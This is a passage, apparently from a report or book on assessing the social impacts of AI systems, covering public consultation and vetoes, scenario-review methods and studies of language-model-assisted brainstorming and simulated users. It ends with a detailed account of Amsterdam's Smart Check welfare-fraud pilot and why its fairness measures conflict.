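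The best answer to empty consultation is to make it easier to expose. Before the first meeting, the office can publish a list of the decisions still open, and afterwards it can publish what it changed. If no decisions are open, it should say so and call the exercise "informing" rather than consultation. Abandoning consultation would not help claimants, because officials would make the same decisions with less information.

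Claimants can explain what a missed payment does to them without predicting how software will develop. Some doubt, however, that people can judge a system that doesn't exist yet. In the Amsterdam workshops, residents discussing cameras concentrated on privacy and being unable to opt out, and only a few groups raised the power that automated surveillance gives to governments. Mock-ups can make a proposal easier to picture, lay people can write their own scenarios, and the office can ask participants again after they have experienced the system in a pilot.

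Groups may also want incompatible things. A claimant with rent due on Friday may accept more errors in return for a faster decision, while one the office has wrongly accused of fraud may not. Consultation can show the decision-maker who would gain or lose, but it can't settle the conflict. The office should report each group's views separately, because an average would hide their disagreement. It may also find an option that suits both groups, such as letting claimants choose a slower decision by a caseworker.

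### When people say that the system should not exist

Institutions find it hardest to accept the results of a consultation when stakeholders reject a technology outright. Detroit's police acquired facial recognition in 2017 under a contract signed without public input or the city council's approval. When the council voted on the technology in September 2020, Petty told members that Detroit was using a racially biased tool on Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. The council let the police keep the technology, and one member explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool.

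Pandey and Saxena argue that the council turned a claim about injustice into one more preference to weigh against others. That is a fair criticism of the reply Petty received, but an elected council can understand an objection and still have reasons to reject it. The 2017 decision is harder to defend, because residents had no chance to object before the police signed.

Giving affected people an absolute veto is also difficult when others have something serious at stake. Parents in Allegheny County suffer if the tool wrongly marks them as dangerous, but a child it might protect can't come to a meeting. The case for a veto is strongest when one group bears most of the harm, can't avoid the system and gains little from it. Housing benefit claimants could be in that position if the money the model saves goes into the council's general budget.

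If the people consulted have no veto, their refusal should at least pause the project until someone outside the project team has reviewed it. The office should publish the objection and explain what the model would achieve that more caseworkers or clearer letters would not. If claimants object to suspensions that begin just before rent is due, the office can change the timing and ask again. If they object to being treated as suspects, adjusting the model won't help, and the reviewer has to decide whether the model's purpose justifies treating them that way.

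Oakland, California, has written part of this approach into law. City departments need the council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. The council must first consider a recommendation from a Privacy Advisory Commission, though it can overrule the commission. It may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil rights will be protected. Amsterdam piloted its welfare-fraud model even though the city's Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, had objected.

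Oakland's system has weaknesses too. The commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested. Detroit's 2021 ordinance has an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police themselves define. A benefits office that gave claimants a similar role would need to give them paid staff and a right to see documents, and set an end date for any emergency use of the model.

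## Scenario review, by people and with language models

A proposed system is easier to judge when you can picture someone using it on a particular day. In a scenario review, a team works through concrete stories or chains of events that could follow from deploying the system. The team mainly looks for second-order effects, the consequences of consequences, which people tend to picture too vaguely to act on. A scenario can be useful even if it never comes true, as long as it shows the team something to change.

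### Wheels, stories and workshops

The Futures Wheel, which the futurist Jerome Glenn described in 1972, needs only a pen and a large sheet of paper. The team writes a change in the middle and asks, "If this occurs, then what happens next?" It writes the answers in a ring around the change, then asks the same question about each new answer for two more rounds. In the last round, facilitators often also ask what new risks and benefits have emerged. Three rounds are usually enough, and when Fröhling and colleagues tried a fourth, it added nothing useful.

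Suppose the council writes in the middle of its wheel that 300 of its 400 befriending clients talk to the companion chatbot every day. Four of the chains might look like this:

| First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| The app records when each client was last active | Staff treat a recent chat as proof that a client is well, and visit less | A client who falls an hour after a chat waits two days for help |
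| Clients get used to a companion that is never tired or busy | They lose patience with friends who talk about their own problems | Friends ring less often, and clients rely on the app even more |
| Clients ask the app about minor symptoms | To be safe, it tells them to see a doctor | The local surgery fills up, and other patients wait longer |
| Shy clients practise making conversation | Some of them feel confident enough to join a choir | The choir gets the members it needs to keep going |

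If the team gives three answers to every question, the finished wheel has 39 entries (3 + 9 + 27).

The third chain ends with people who may never have heard of the app. Telling someone with a sore knee to see a doctor is sensible, and anyone testing the app's replies would probably approve that advice every time. The second chain is a loop, because clients who rely on the app more will have even less patience with their friends. It also seems to contradict the fourth, in which the app makes people more sociable. Both could be true of different clients, so the team should keep both and work out how to tell, a month after launch, which one applies to each client.

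*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) uses a version of the wheel in which participants add a first-round consequence only if everyone finds it plausible. This keeps the wheel small, but it could exclude the most valuable entries, because sometimes only one person in the room has seen a particular hazard. It would be safer to include a disputed entry and write the objection next to it.

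Other formats rely on stories. In *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) ask lay people as well as professionals to write them. The researchers object that companies and experts usually decide which effects of AI count, and that European law mainly requires identifying risks that are already known or "reasonably foreseeable".

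The procedure works in a survey or a workshop. Organisers recruit a mix of people, including developers, professional users, ordinary users and members of marginalised groups. Participants read about what the technology can do, where it falls short and how it is developing, along with advice on what makes a good story. Each person then writes a story alone about how the technology might affect people. Afterwards, the writers can explain the values behind their stories, suggest ways to prevent the harm, or judge whether a proposed law would help. The organisers label the impacts in each story, group similar ones and count them, keeping quotations to preserve the detail.

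For the companion chatbot, a volunteer might write about a client who tells the app on Monday that her new tablets make her dizzy. The app replies sympathetically. The volunteer who used to ring her on Tuesdays no longer does, and on Wednesday she falls. The council could label this story "missed warning" and count how many others have the same theme. The count would show how often people think of this harm, which may have little to do with how often it would happen.

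Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that the introductory material can bias the stories. If the council's leaflet is mostly about privacy, the stories will be too. The method also requires money to pay participants and analyse their stories, and some people can't or won't take part. A client with early dementia might struggle to write a page, but she could tell her story to someone she trusts.

Doteveryone, a British think tank that has since closed, designed consequence scanning for software teams that need a quicker method because they release new features every few weeks. The team and a few outsiders list the intended and unintended consequences of a feature, then decide which good ones to encourage and which bad ones to reduce. They also separate the consequences they can act on themselves from those they can only influence or monitor.

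For example, if the start-up planned to have the app ring clients every morning, it could act on the risk of waking people by letting them choose the time. It could only influence the council's decision about whether to stop other morning checks, and it could monitor how many clients stopped answering. Sorting concerns this way gives each one a next step, which a wheel or a story doesn't do by itself. However, none of the experiments described below tested consequence scanning, so the argument for it is that it's convenient.

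*Scenarios in Computing Research*, by Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, reviews 59 papers published from January 2015 to January 2025 in which researchers used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. The review identifies five main purposes: learning what stakeholders need and value, helping marginalised groups imagine technological futures, provoking ethical reflection, anticipating threats and risks, and exploring, before a technology's launch, how people might perceive it and what it might do. The number of papers rose from an average of two a year in 2015–2020 to 15 in 2024. Twenty-one of the 59 were mainly about AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later. The review covers only the library of one publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery, so it reflects researchers' interests and provides little evidence of what companies do.

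These purposes require different amounts of participation. A team can list threats without meeting anyone, but it has to involve people to learn what they value. Barnett and colleagues argue that scenarios can work at any level of participation, from consulting people to letting them own the project. At the lowest level, the council's clients might comment on a story the start-up wrote. At the highest, they might choose which futures to explore and decide what to do with the results. The term "scenario building" therefore doesn't indicate how much say participants had.

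### Early tools based on language models

Since 2023, researchers have used language models for part of this work. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that starts from a short description of an AI product, such as software that screens job applicants. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, suggests stakeholders for an ethical matrix like ECHO's, but with columns for faulty behaviours that the user chooses, such as rejecting a qualified applicant. For each cell, the system writes the start of a story in which the reader is that stakeholder when the fault occurs. Crowdworkers and GPT-3 then complete the story with a possible harm.

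For five products, 98 crowdworkers and GPT-3 listed 4,113 possible harms. The crowd and the model found similar numbers of distinct harms, but of different types, so together they covered more than either did alone. Nine responsible AI professionals reviewed the results and found stakeholders and harms they thought they would have missed. They disagreed about whether a team should see such a list at the start or only after making its own. They also suggested that the tool replaces the work of thinking of harms with the demanding work of reviewing them. At half a minute per harm, reviewing the average of about 820 harms for one product would take almost seven hours.

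*FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that appears beside the window where people write instructions for a language model. Like RiskLens, it shows past incidents related to the product. It also draws an editable tree of possible uses, the people each use might affect and the harms they might suffer.

Wang and colleagues tested two versions of Farsight with 42 people recruited at Google. Fourteen used both the full version and a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice on modelling harm with Shelby's taxonomy. They listed about four more harms with Farsight than with the guide, but they could count harms the model had written if they agreed with them and would report them to colleagues. Raters found no significant difference in how likely or severe the harms were.

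The ratings don't show that the extra harms were just as good. Three raters scored each harm, and they barely agreed. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Ratings this noisy could easily hide a real difference. Four of the seven raters also co-wrote the paper, although they didn't know which tool had produced which harm.

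Language models can also write complete scenarios, but early results depended heavily on the instructions. An earlier study had used stories by a varied group of people to list 50 effects of generative AI on the news media, grouped into ten themes. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos asked GPT-4 for ten stories on each theme. For well-being, nine of the ten stories discussed mental harm and none mentioned physical harm. The model covered every listed effect for only one theme, trustworthiness. The comparison favours the human writers, since the list came from their stories, but it shows how a model can repeat the same few ideas when its instructions are broad.

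The researchers got a better spread of effects by asking for each one by name. They then had GPT-4 rewrite the stories as if a European transparency rule for AI were in force, and 234 people rated them. The raters thought the rule would reduce harms to work and well-being but do little about social cohesion or security. The council could test its own remedies by rewriting stories too. For example, it could add an alert about dizziness to the volunteer's story. If the client still falls because nobody reads the alert before Thursday, the remedy isn't good enough.

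### Futures Wheels drawn by simulated agents

In a 2026 study, Fröhling and colleagues had language models draw entire Futures Wheels for four products: a chatbot companion, a soft toy that answers children's questions about science, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a "death app" that matches people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying. Chatbot companions are already widely used, while the death app is only a concept.

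Six simulated participants, or agents, contributed to each wheel. They all ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and differed only in their attitude to AI: alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90 percent of the final consequences were risks. The agents brainstormed about each product but did not act as its users, unlike the simulated populations in some trials.

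Each agent worked alone for three rounds, then sorted its final consequences into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicates. Fröhling's group repeated the process 30 times for each product. The average number of consequences per run ranged from 86 for the toy to 110 for the griefbot, which left 27 and 47 distinct risks, respectively. Each run took about two minutes and cost about seven US cents.

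For comparison, 42 experts and 42 lay people drew wheels individually on a website. Eighteen people in each group could ask an AI system for suggestions. Without AI, lay people produced 14 to 20 distinct risks per product. Fröhling and colleagues report a range of 7 to 17 for experts, but their breakdown by topic lists 30 expert risks for the chatbot companion, compared with 25 from the agents. With AI, experts produced 23 to 32 and lay people 13 to 23.

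The three groups also wrote about different things. The agents wrote mostly about institutions and markets, and one wrote that chatbot companions would lead to "pervasive disruptions in international digital commerce". Experts wrote that a companion might fail to respond appropriately in a mental health crisis, or that its users might stay away from people they love. Lay people tended to describe harm to an individual. One wrote of the griefbot, "I would feel more disconnected from the world."

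None of the agents' final risks were environmental, and neither were any of the risks from the 84 people. More runs would probably not have filled this gap, since few new risks appeared after about 20 runs and the mix of topics hardly changed. Two other models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-5, also listed almost no environmental consequences. A team that wants to know about electricity use or electronic waste should ask about them directly.

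A separate group of 290 experts rated the risks without knowing who or what had produced them. They judged whether each risk was systemic and scored other qualities from 1 to 5. The averages for agents and for people without AI help were as follows:

| Rating | Toy: agents / people | Griefbot: agents / people | Death app: agents / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that called the risk systemic | 86% / 68% | 78% / 52% | 78% / 63% |
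| Likelihood | 3.79 / 3.71 | 3.71 / 3.12 | 3.79 / 3.81 |
| Severity | 3.69 / 3.44 | 3.68 / 3.40 | 3.78 / 3.54 |
| Usefulness | 3.73 / 3.85 | 4.03 / 3.16 | 3.96 / 3.80 |
| Rater would need to learn more to use it | 3.60 / 2.54 | 3.63 / 2.75 | 3.65 / 2.95 |

These averages don't support Fröhling and colleagues' statement that people's risks seemed likelier and more severe than the agents'. The agents' risks scored slightly higher on severity for all three products, and only the griefbot showed a clear difference in likelihood. The paper gives no such comparison for the chatbot companion. People's most consistent advantage was that their risks were easier to understand and use.

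The agents' lead on systemic risks is also less impressive than it looks, because their third-round instructions included a definition of a systemic consequence adapted from European AI rules, and the raters used a definition from the same source. Different experts also rated each set of risks, with 170 rating the agents' and the other 120 rating the people's, so small differences may reflect who did the rating.

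Interviews with seven specialists, four of them doctoral candidates, revealed more. The specialists rejected some of the risks the agents generated, such as data breaches, because they applied to any AI product, and others because they had no convincing link to the product in question. One specialist, for example, doubted that griefbots could cause social cohesion to collapse. The specialists also added 19 risks. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was harming them, and whether the school or the police would find out. A toy company could act on that question before selling any toys by deciding who should receive such a disclosure, but it could do much less about a risk like "increased social isolation".

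Fröhling and colleagues recommend using agents for breadth and experts for judgement. Their results only partly support this, because the agents' breadth was mostly institutional and social, and the experts supplied new ideas as well as judgement.

### AI help during a team workshop

People in Fröhling's study worked alone, but product teams usually discuss risks together. Govers and colleagues tested AI help for teams in ten workshops with 54 participants. Each team listed benefits, risks and mitigations for either a chatbot companion or a medical system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Some chatbot teams brainstormed without a set method. The other teams used either the Futures Wheel or empathy mapping, which involves imagining what a particular person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels.

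Half the teams had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4.1, in a panel beside their shared board. On request, it gave hints, refined ideas, grouped notes or found related incidents. The teams produced these totals:

| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
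| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

For the chatbot, teams with AI help listed 48 percent more items in total but only 20 percent more risks, as much of the increase came from benefits. For kidney allocation, they listed about 10 percent more risks and twice as many mitigations.

Raters also preferred the AI-assisted work on the chatbot. They rated the risks identified with AI as more plausible (an average of 3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.56 without AI) and more severe (3.56, compared with 3.30), but not more novel. For kidney allocation, most measures showed no significant difference, although AI-assisted teams identified risks more specific to that use and proposed slightly more effective mitigations.

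Govers and colleagues conclude that AI amplifies the expertise a team already has. Most people can tell whether a suggestion about a companion chatbot makes sense, but few can do so for organ allocation. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Ten workshops covered ten combinations of product, method and AI help, so each combination seems to have had only one team. A single well-informed participant could therefore have made a large difference. The raters worked in law or AI engineering and might not have recognised an important insight about transplants. Much stronger models have appeared since the workshops in mid-2025, so AI might now be more helpful with specialised medical products.

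The two 2026 studies differ on what language models contribute. In Fröhling's study, the risks that agents identified were more systemic than those identified by people. In the study by Govers and colleagues, people suggested broader and longer-term risks, while the AI mostly raised problems with the model's capabilities. The instructions may explain the difference, since Fröhling's agents had to look for effects on markets and society, while Govers's teams had to find risks that a developer could realistically address. Govers's participants also discussed risks in groups, which may lead to broader ideas than filling in a web page alone, as Fröhling's participants did.

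With AI help, participants were also less anxious about the chatbot, more confident that they could assess its risks, and more willing to use it or recommend it to a friend. On a scale of 1 to 5, willingness averaged 2.74 with AI help and 1.97 without. Govers's group presents these changes as improvements. Lower anxiety may help people think, but a team that has just listed dozens of risks has no obvious reason to feel better about the product, and a team that feels reassured may stop looking for more risks.

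Participants found it intrusive when an early version of the assistant offered ideas every five to seven minutes, and one called this "patronising". They preferred to think of their own ideas first and ask for help when they got stuck. Govers and colleagues therefore recommend using AI sparingly at the start and more as the session goes on.

At the council, the team would first write down its own ideas about the companion chatbot. If it ran out of ideas, it could ask AI for a hint, such as "Think about people who share a home with a client", and work out the harm itself. AI could also check facts at this stage. When the team sorted its notes, AI could group similar ones, find duplicates and point out neglected themes. Near the end, AI could suggest mitigations or an unlikely event to start a new discussion. It could also take notes throughout.

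This advice is weakest at the end of the session, when AI does the most and people are short of time. One participant said that under time pressure, the team became "less critical of what the tool said". The council could set aside AI suggestions from the last half hour and review them on another day.

### Ratings and real harm

In all these experiments, people judged hypothetical harms, and nobody followed a product to see which ones occurred. A high plausibility score means that a risk fits what the raters already believe. A risk such as "users may become lonelier" will score well. But at Kenwood High School, police handcuffed a student after reviewers had cancelled the alert, which a rater might well have called unlikely.

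Raters can agree with each other because they share a mistaken expectation. The raters in Govers's study agreed quite closely, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, but that doesn't show that their expectations were right. Adding raters would make the averages more precise but no better as a guide to what will happen.

A better test would be to give teams a description of a real product as it stood before launch and count how many of its later harms they list. If a language model is used, the harms must have come to light after its training, because otherwise it could repeat them from its training data. Researchers could also seal the lists for a hundred new products and compare them two years later with the harms that occurred. Until someone does this, the experiments can show that a method produces more ideas, or ideas that people prefer, but not that it prevents more harm.

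### Vivid stories, long lists and lost practice

A detailed story can make a harm seem more likely than it is, because each added event makes the story easier to picture but less probable as a whole. In the example of the client who falls after a chat, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that staff start to treat recent chats as proof of well-being, a 40 percent chance that they then cut visits, and a 10 percent chance that, within a year, a client then lies injured for two days. Each step sounds reasonable, but the whole chain has a 2 percent chance (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1).

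The instructions for Fröhling's agents probably make this worse, because they tell each agent to state consequences as "a present certainty, not as a future possibility". The resulting sentences are clear but leave out the doubt that a reader needs to see. Fröhling and colleagues warn that people may mistake polished output for a validated assessment. A team can restore some of the doubt by writing a rough probability next to each arrow on the wheel, along with any evidence for it. One unlikely chain isn't enough reason to dismiss the harm, though. A client could also lie undiscovered because a volunteer has left or a relative has stopped ringing, so the total risk is higher than 2 percent.

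Someone also has to decide which harms on a long list to deal with first. The specialists in Fröhling's study placed risks on a grid by likelihood and severity. For the toy, between 48 and 79 percent of the risks they considered systemic fell in the zone for the most serious risks. A grid that puts most risks in the top category is little help to a team that has time to fix only a few. The team could instead choose the five risks it would most regret ignoring and give a reason for each. It should keep the rest of the list, because a low-ranked risk may become urgent when the product or its users change.

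A team may also learn less if it relies on a model to think of possible harms. People who work out for themselves why a client might lie undiscovered are more likely to remember the reason when someone proposes cutting visits a year later. One participant in Govers's workshops worried that AI was "teaching them not to think". Fewer than a quarter of the ideas in those workshops came directly from the AI, so these teams had not relied on it for most of their ideas, but a busier team might.

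The evidence on learning is more encouraging. Wang and colleagues asked people to list harms on their own before and after using either Farsight or the written guide. Those who used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms the second time, while those who used the guide listed slightly fewer. Many also changed their approach, starting from the people who might use a product instead of the ways the software could fail. But the second task came in the same session and involved a very similar product, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after months of relying on such a tool.

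As with a harm taxonomy, the council's staff should write their own lists before anyone opens the assistant. If the assistant suggests a harm that nobody had thought of, someone on the team should explain in their own words how it could happen to a particular client. A suggestion that nobody can explain may be wrong, or it may involve a subject the team doesn't understand, in which case the council needs to find someone who does.

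## Trials before full release: simulations, pilots and staged rollout

A scenario review produces predictions, and a trial can show whether some of them are right. A team can run a trial on simulated people, on volunteers in a mock-up, on real cases or on a growing share of its customers. As the trial gets closer to ordinary use, it can reveal more, but it can also hurt more people. For the council's companion chatbot, the options might look like this:

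| Trial | What it might show | Who could get hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users: a language model plays thousands of clients | The app gives wrong advice in long conversations | Nobody |
| Mock-up: volunteers spend an afternoon with an imitation of the app | People say more to an app that remembers their names | The volunteers, who have agreed to take part |
| Shadow run: the app's alert system reads notes of past phone calls, but nobody acts on its alerts | It misses half the alarms that volunteers raised | Nobody, unless the notes leak |
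| Pilot: 40 clients use the app for three months | Some clients with dementia think the app is a person | Those 40 clients |
| Staged release: 40 clients, then 150, then all 400, with monitoring | Volunteers start to leave | A growing number of clients |

### Simulated people

Developers often test conversational software on language models that play the customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how realistic these simulated customers are. They used τ-bench, a standard test in which a customer, normally played by a language model, asks an AI agent to change a flight or return a purchase. They had 451 people work through the same 165 tasks as 31 models, then scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, its success with the agent and its ratings matched those of real people. The best model scored 76.0,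 while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of complaining. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with real people. Simulated befriending clients would probably have the same fault. One might report at once that her new tablets make her dizzy, while a real client might mention it in passing after talking about her neighbour for twenty minutes. An app could respond well to the simulated client but miss the real client's warning.

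Simulated customers also represent some people worse than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran part of the same test with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. The agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer, so a developer could improve its results just by changing the simulator.

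A more ambitious approach is to build a digital twin, a language model that imitates a particular person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On a separate measure of accuracy, the twins scored 0.748, versions given only a person's demographic details scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629.

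The twins were not much better at predicting averages. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' error was about the same as the error expected from a sample of ten real people. A council with 400 clients could therefore learn as much about their average views by asking ten of them.

Teams often want to know how people will respond to a change, such as a new warning or a payment. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could predict such responses, using two real trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. They described each participant and intervention to GPT-4o and four open-weight models, and asked how likely the person was to get vaccinated. Without any results from the trials, the models misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points. Even after training on related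 trials and surveys, the four open-weight models estimated that a payment of 200 kronor in Sweden would change the vaccination rate by 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. The actual effect was a rise of 4.7 points.

Batistoni's group then trained the models on data from a fifth of the participants. The predicted vaccination rates came close to the real ones, but the models mostly copied the effects in that fifth, including those due to chance. In the Swedish sample, the payment had by chance raised vaccination by only 1.6 points, and models trained on that sample alone predicted a rise of between 1.6 and 2.8 points. A simulated population can therefore look realistic and still poorly predict the effects of an intervention.

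Newer models do much better when researchers ask them for a forecast directly, without simulating anyone. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans of recent economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, whose results came out after the models' training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a guess based on the average effect in the other papers. For something that half of people do anyway, 0.053 standard deviations is about 2.7 percentage points. An error of that size is small enough to reject an estimate of 45 points for the Swedish payment, but it would still be more than half of the real effect.

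A forecast like this costs little, so a team might as well get one before paying for a pilot. But someone first has to choose which outcome to forecast, and if the council asks only about loneliness, it will learn nothing about the lunch club.

Simulations can also show effects that don't exist. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of attempts to replace participants with models, reports that simulations produced significant results for up to 83 percent of effects that were not significant in people. A false alarm about a harm may only waste time, but a false result about a remedy is more dangerous because the team may come to rely on, for example, a warning that real people ignore.

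It is safer to use simulated people to decide what to test on real people. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* that simulated participants responded in the same direction as people in three foreign-policy experiments, but could misjudge the size of an effect.

Better models may narrow these gaps, but the evidence is mixed. *SimBench* (2025), which compared 45 models on 20 datasets, found that larger models reproduced a group's answers better, though all the models had more trouble with specific demographic groups. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. Reproducing a group's answers and simulating a customer are different skills, so a team would have to check a new simulator against real people doing the same task.

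### Experiments in mocked-up futures

People can also try a simulation of a technology that doesn't exist yet. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes placing participants in a simulated future, varying its features in a controlled way, and measuring what the participants think and do. The paper presents this as a way out of the Collingridge dilemma.

The simplest simulation is a written description, which leaves participants to imagine the details. Pictures, mock apps and virtual reality supply more of them, and some researchers have gone as far as building expensive habitats for simulated missions to Mars. Studies of self-driving cars have moved from written descriptions to virtual reality. Early studies found that people, as citizens, wanted cars to save as many lives as possible in an unavoidable crash, but as customers they wanted cars that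 protected their passengers. Regulators could learn about that conflict years before anyone could buy such a car.

Researchers can also have a hidden person produce the machine's responses, a technique known as "Wizard of Oz". Suppose the start-up is thinking of adding a voice that rings clients every morning. Before building it, staff could spend a week calling volunteers themselves, using a script and a synthetic voice. They might ask only half of the volunteers about their friends, then count how many people in each group rang a friend that day. The start-up would have to tell the volunteers beforehand that parts of the service might be simulated.

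Rahwan and colleagues identify three reasons why such an experiment might not predict real behaviour. First, today's participants may not act as future users would. Second, the technology may turn out differently. About twenty years ago, for example, researchers asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their thinking, but nanotechnology has not developed that way. Third, society may change, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. A more realistic mock-up helps only with the first problem.

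Rahwan's group therefore recommends studying technologies that have reached at least level 4, a small-scale prototype, on a nine-level scale developed by NASA. Of the four products for which agents drew Futures Wheels, the chatbot companion, the toy and the griefbot would qualify, since Fröhling and colleagues place them at level 5 or higher, but the death app, at level 2, would not. The group also recommends studying moderate effects that appear quickly. For example, an experiment can measure whether parents would accept choosing an embryo's traits, but not how the stigma attached to the unwanted traits would change over the following decades.

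### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam's trial of Smart Check, a model that screened welfare applications, is one of the best-documented pilots of an AI system. The city began designing the model in 2019, the year a scandal broke over a national system that had helped officials wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of benefit fraud. At the time, caseworkers screened every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped the model would send fewer people to investigators and be right more often. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

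The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of algorithm that lets staff see how each feature affects the score. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model recommended investigating applicants who scored above 0.56.

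The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. The city used fewer variables and dropped age in response to the council's comments. In March 2022 the council still wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It also called the model disproportionate, because only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

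The city carried on, and in May 2022 it did a shadow run of the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few institutions do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction, and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

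To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the opposite among cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the model's learned association between suspicion and features more common among migrants. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at about the same rate. The city stated in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better at choosing applications to investigate.

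In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model, this time with possible consequences for the applicants. The model recommended more investigations than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved one. It was biased again, now against women and Dutch nationals. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot.

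### Why the fairness measures conflict

Whether a model is biased, and against whom, depends partly on how one counts its mistakes. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of Smart Check:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
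| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model seems to have treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures, but Dutch applicants worse on the share of flags that were wrong. Out of 10,000 Dutch applicants, it would flag 3,458, and 1,370 of those flags (about 40 percent) would be wrong. Out of 10,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would flag 5,304, and more of those flags would be wrong (1,768), but they would make up a smaller share (about 33 percent).

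These results can all be true because the groups had different base rates, the share of people who warranted investigation according to the city's labels. The last row of the table has enough information to calculate them. If 1,370 wrongful flags were 25.86 percent of the Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation, there were about 5,298 such applicants, so the other 4,702 did warrant it. The same calculation for non-Dutch applicants gives 4,029 who did not and 5,971 who did. The base rates were therefore about 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants.

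The city chose to equalise the second measure, wrongful flags as a share of all applicants, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. If it had reduced wrongful flags among non-Dutch applicants from 1,768 to 1,370 and left the 3,536 correct flags unchanged, the share of their flags that were wrong would have fallen to 28 percent (1,370 of 4,906). The gap with Dutch applicants in that share would have grown from 6 points to 12, and anyone who judged the model by that gap would have concluded that the correction made it less fair.

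The city could instead have matched the groups on both wrongful and correct flags. With 1,370 wrongful and 2,088 correct flags in each group, the first three measures would be equal. But a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have a 34 percent chance of being flagged (1,370 out of 4,029), compared with 26 percent for a Dutch applicant. Better predictions would not remove the conflict, since a model that never made a mistake would still flag 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of Dutch applicants.

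Someone therefore has to decide which inequality matters most. Amsterdam's choice is easy to defend because a needless investigation can be frightening and delay a payment, but it was political as well as technical. The base rates are also open to question because they depend on staff's judgements about what warranted investigation. The city admitted these were subjective, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect bias in those judgements.

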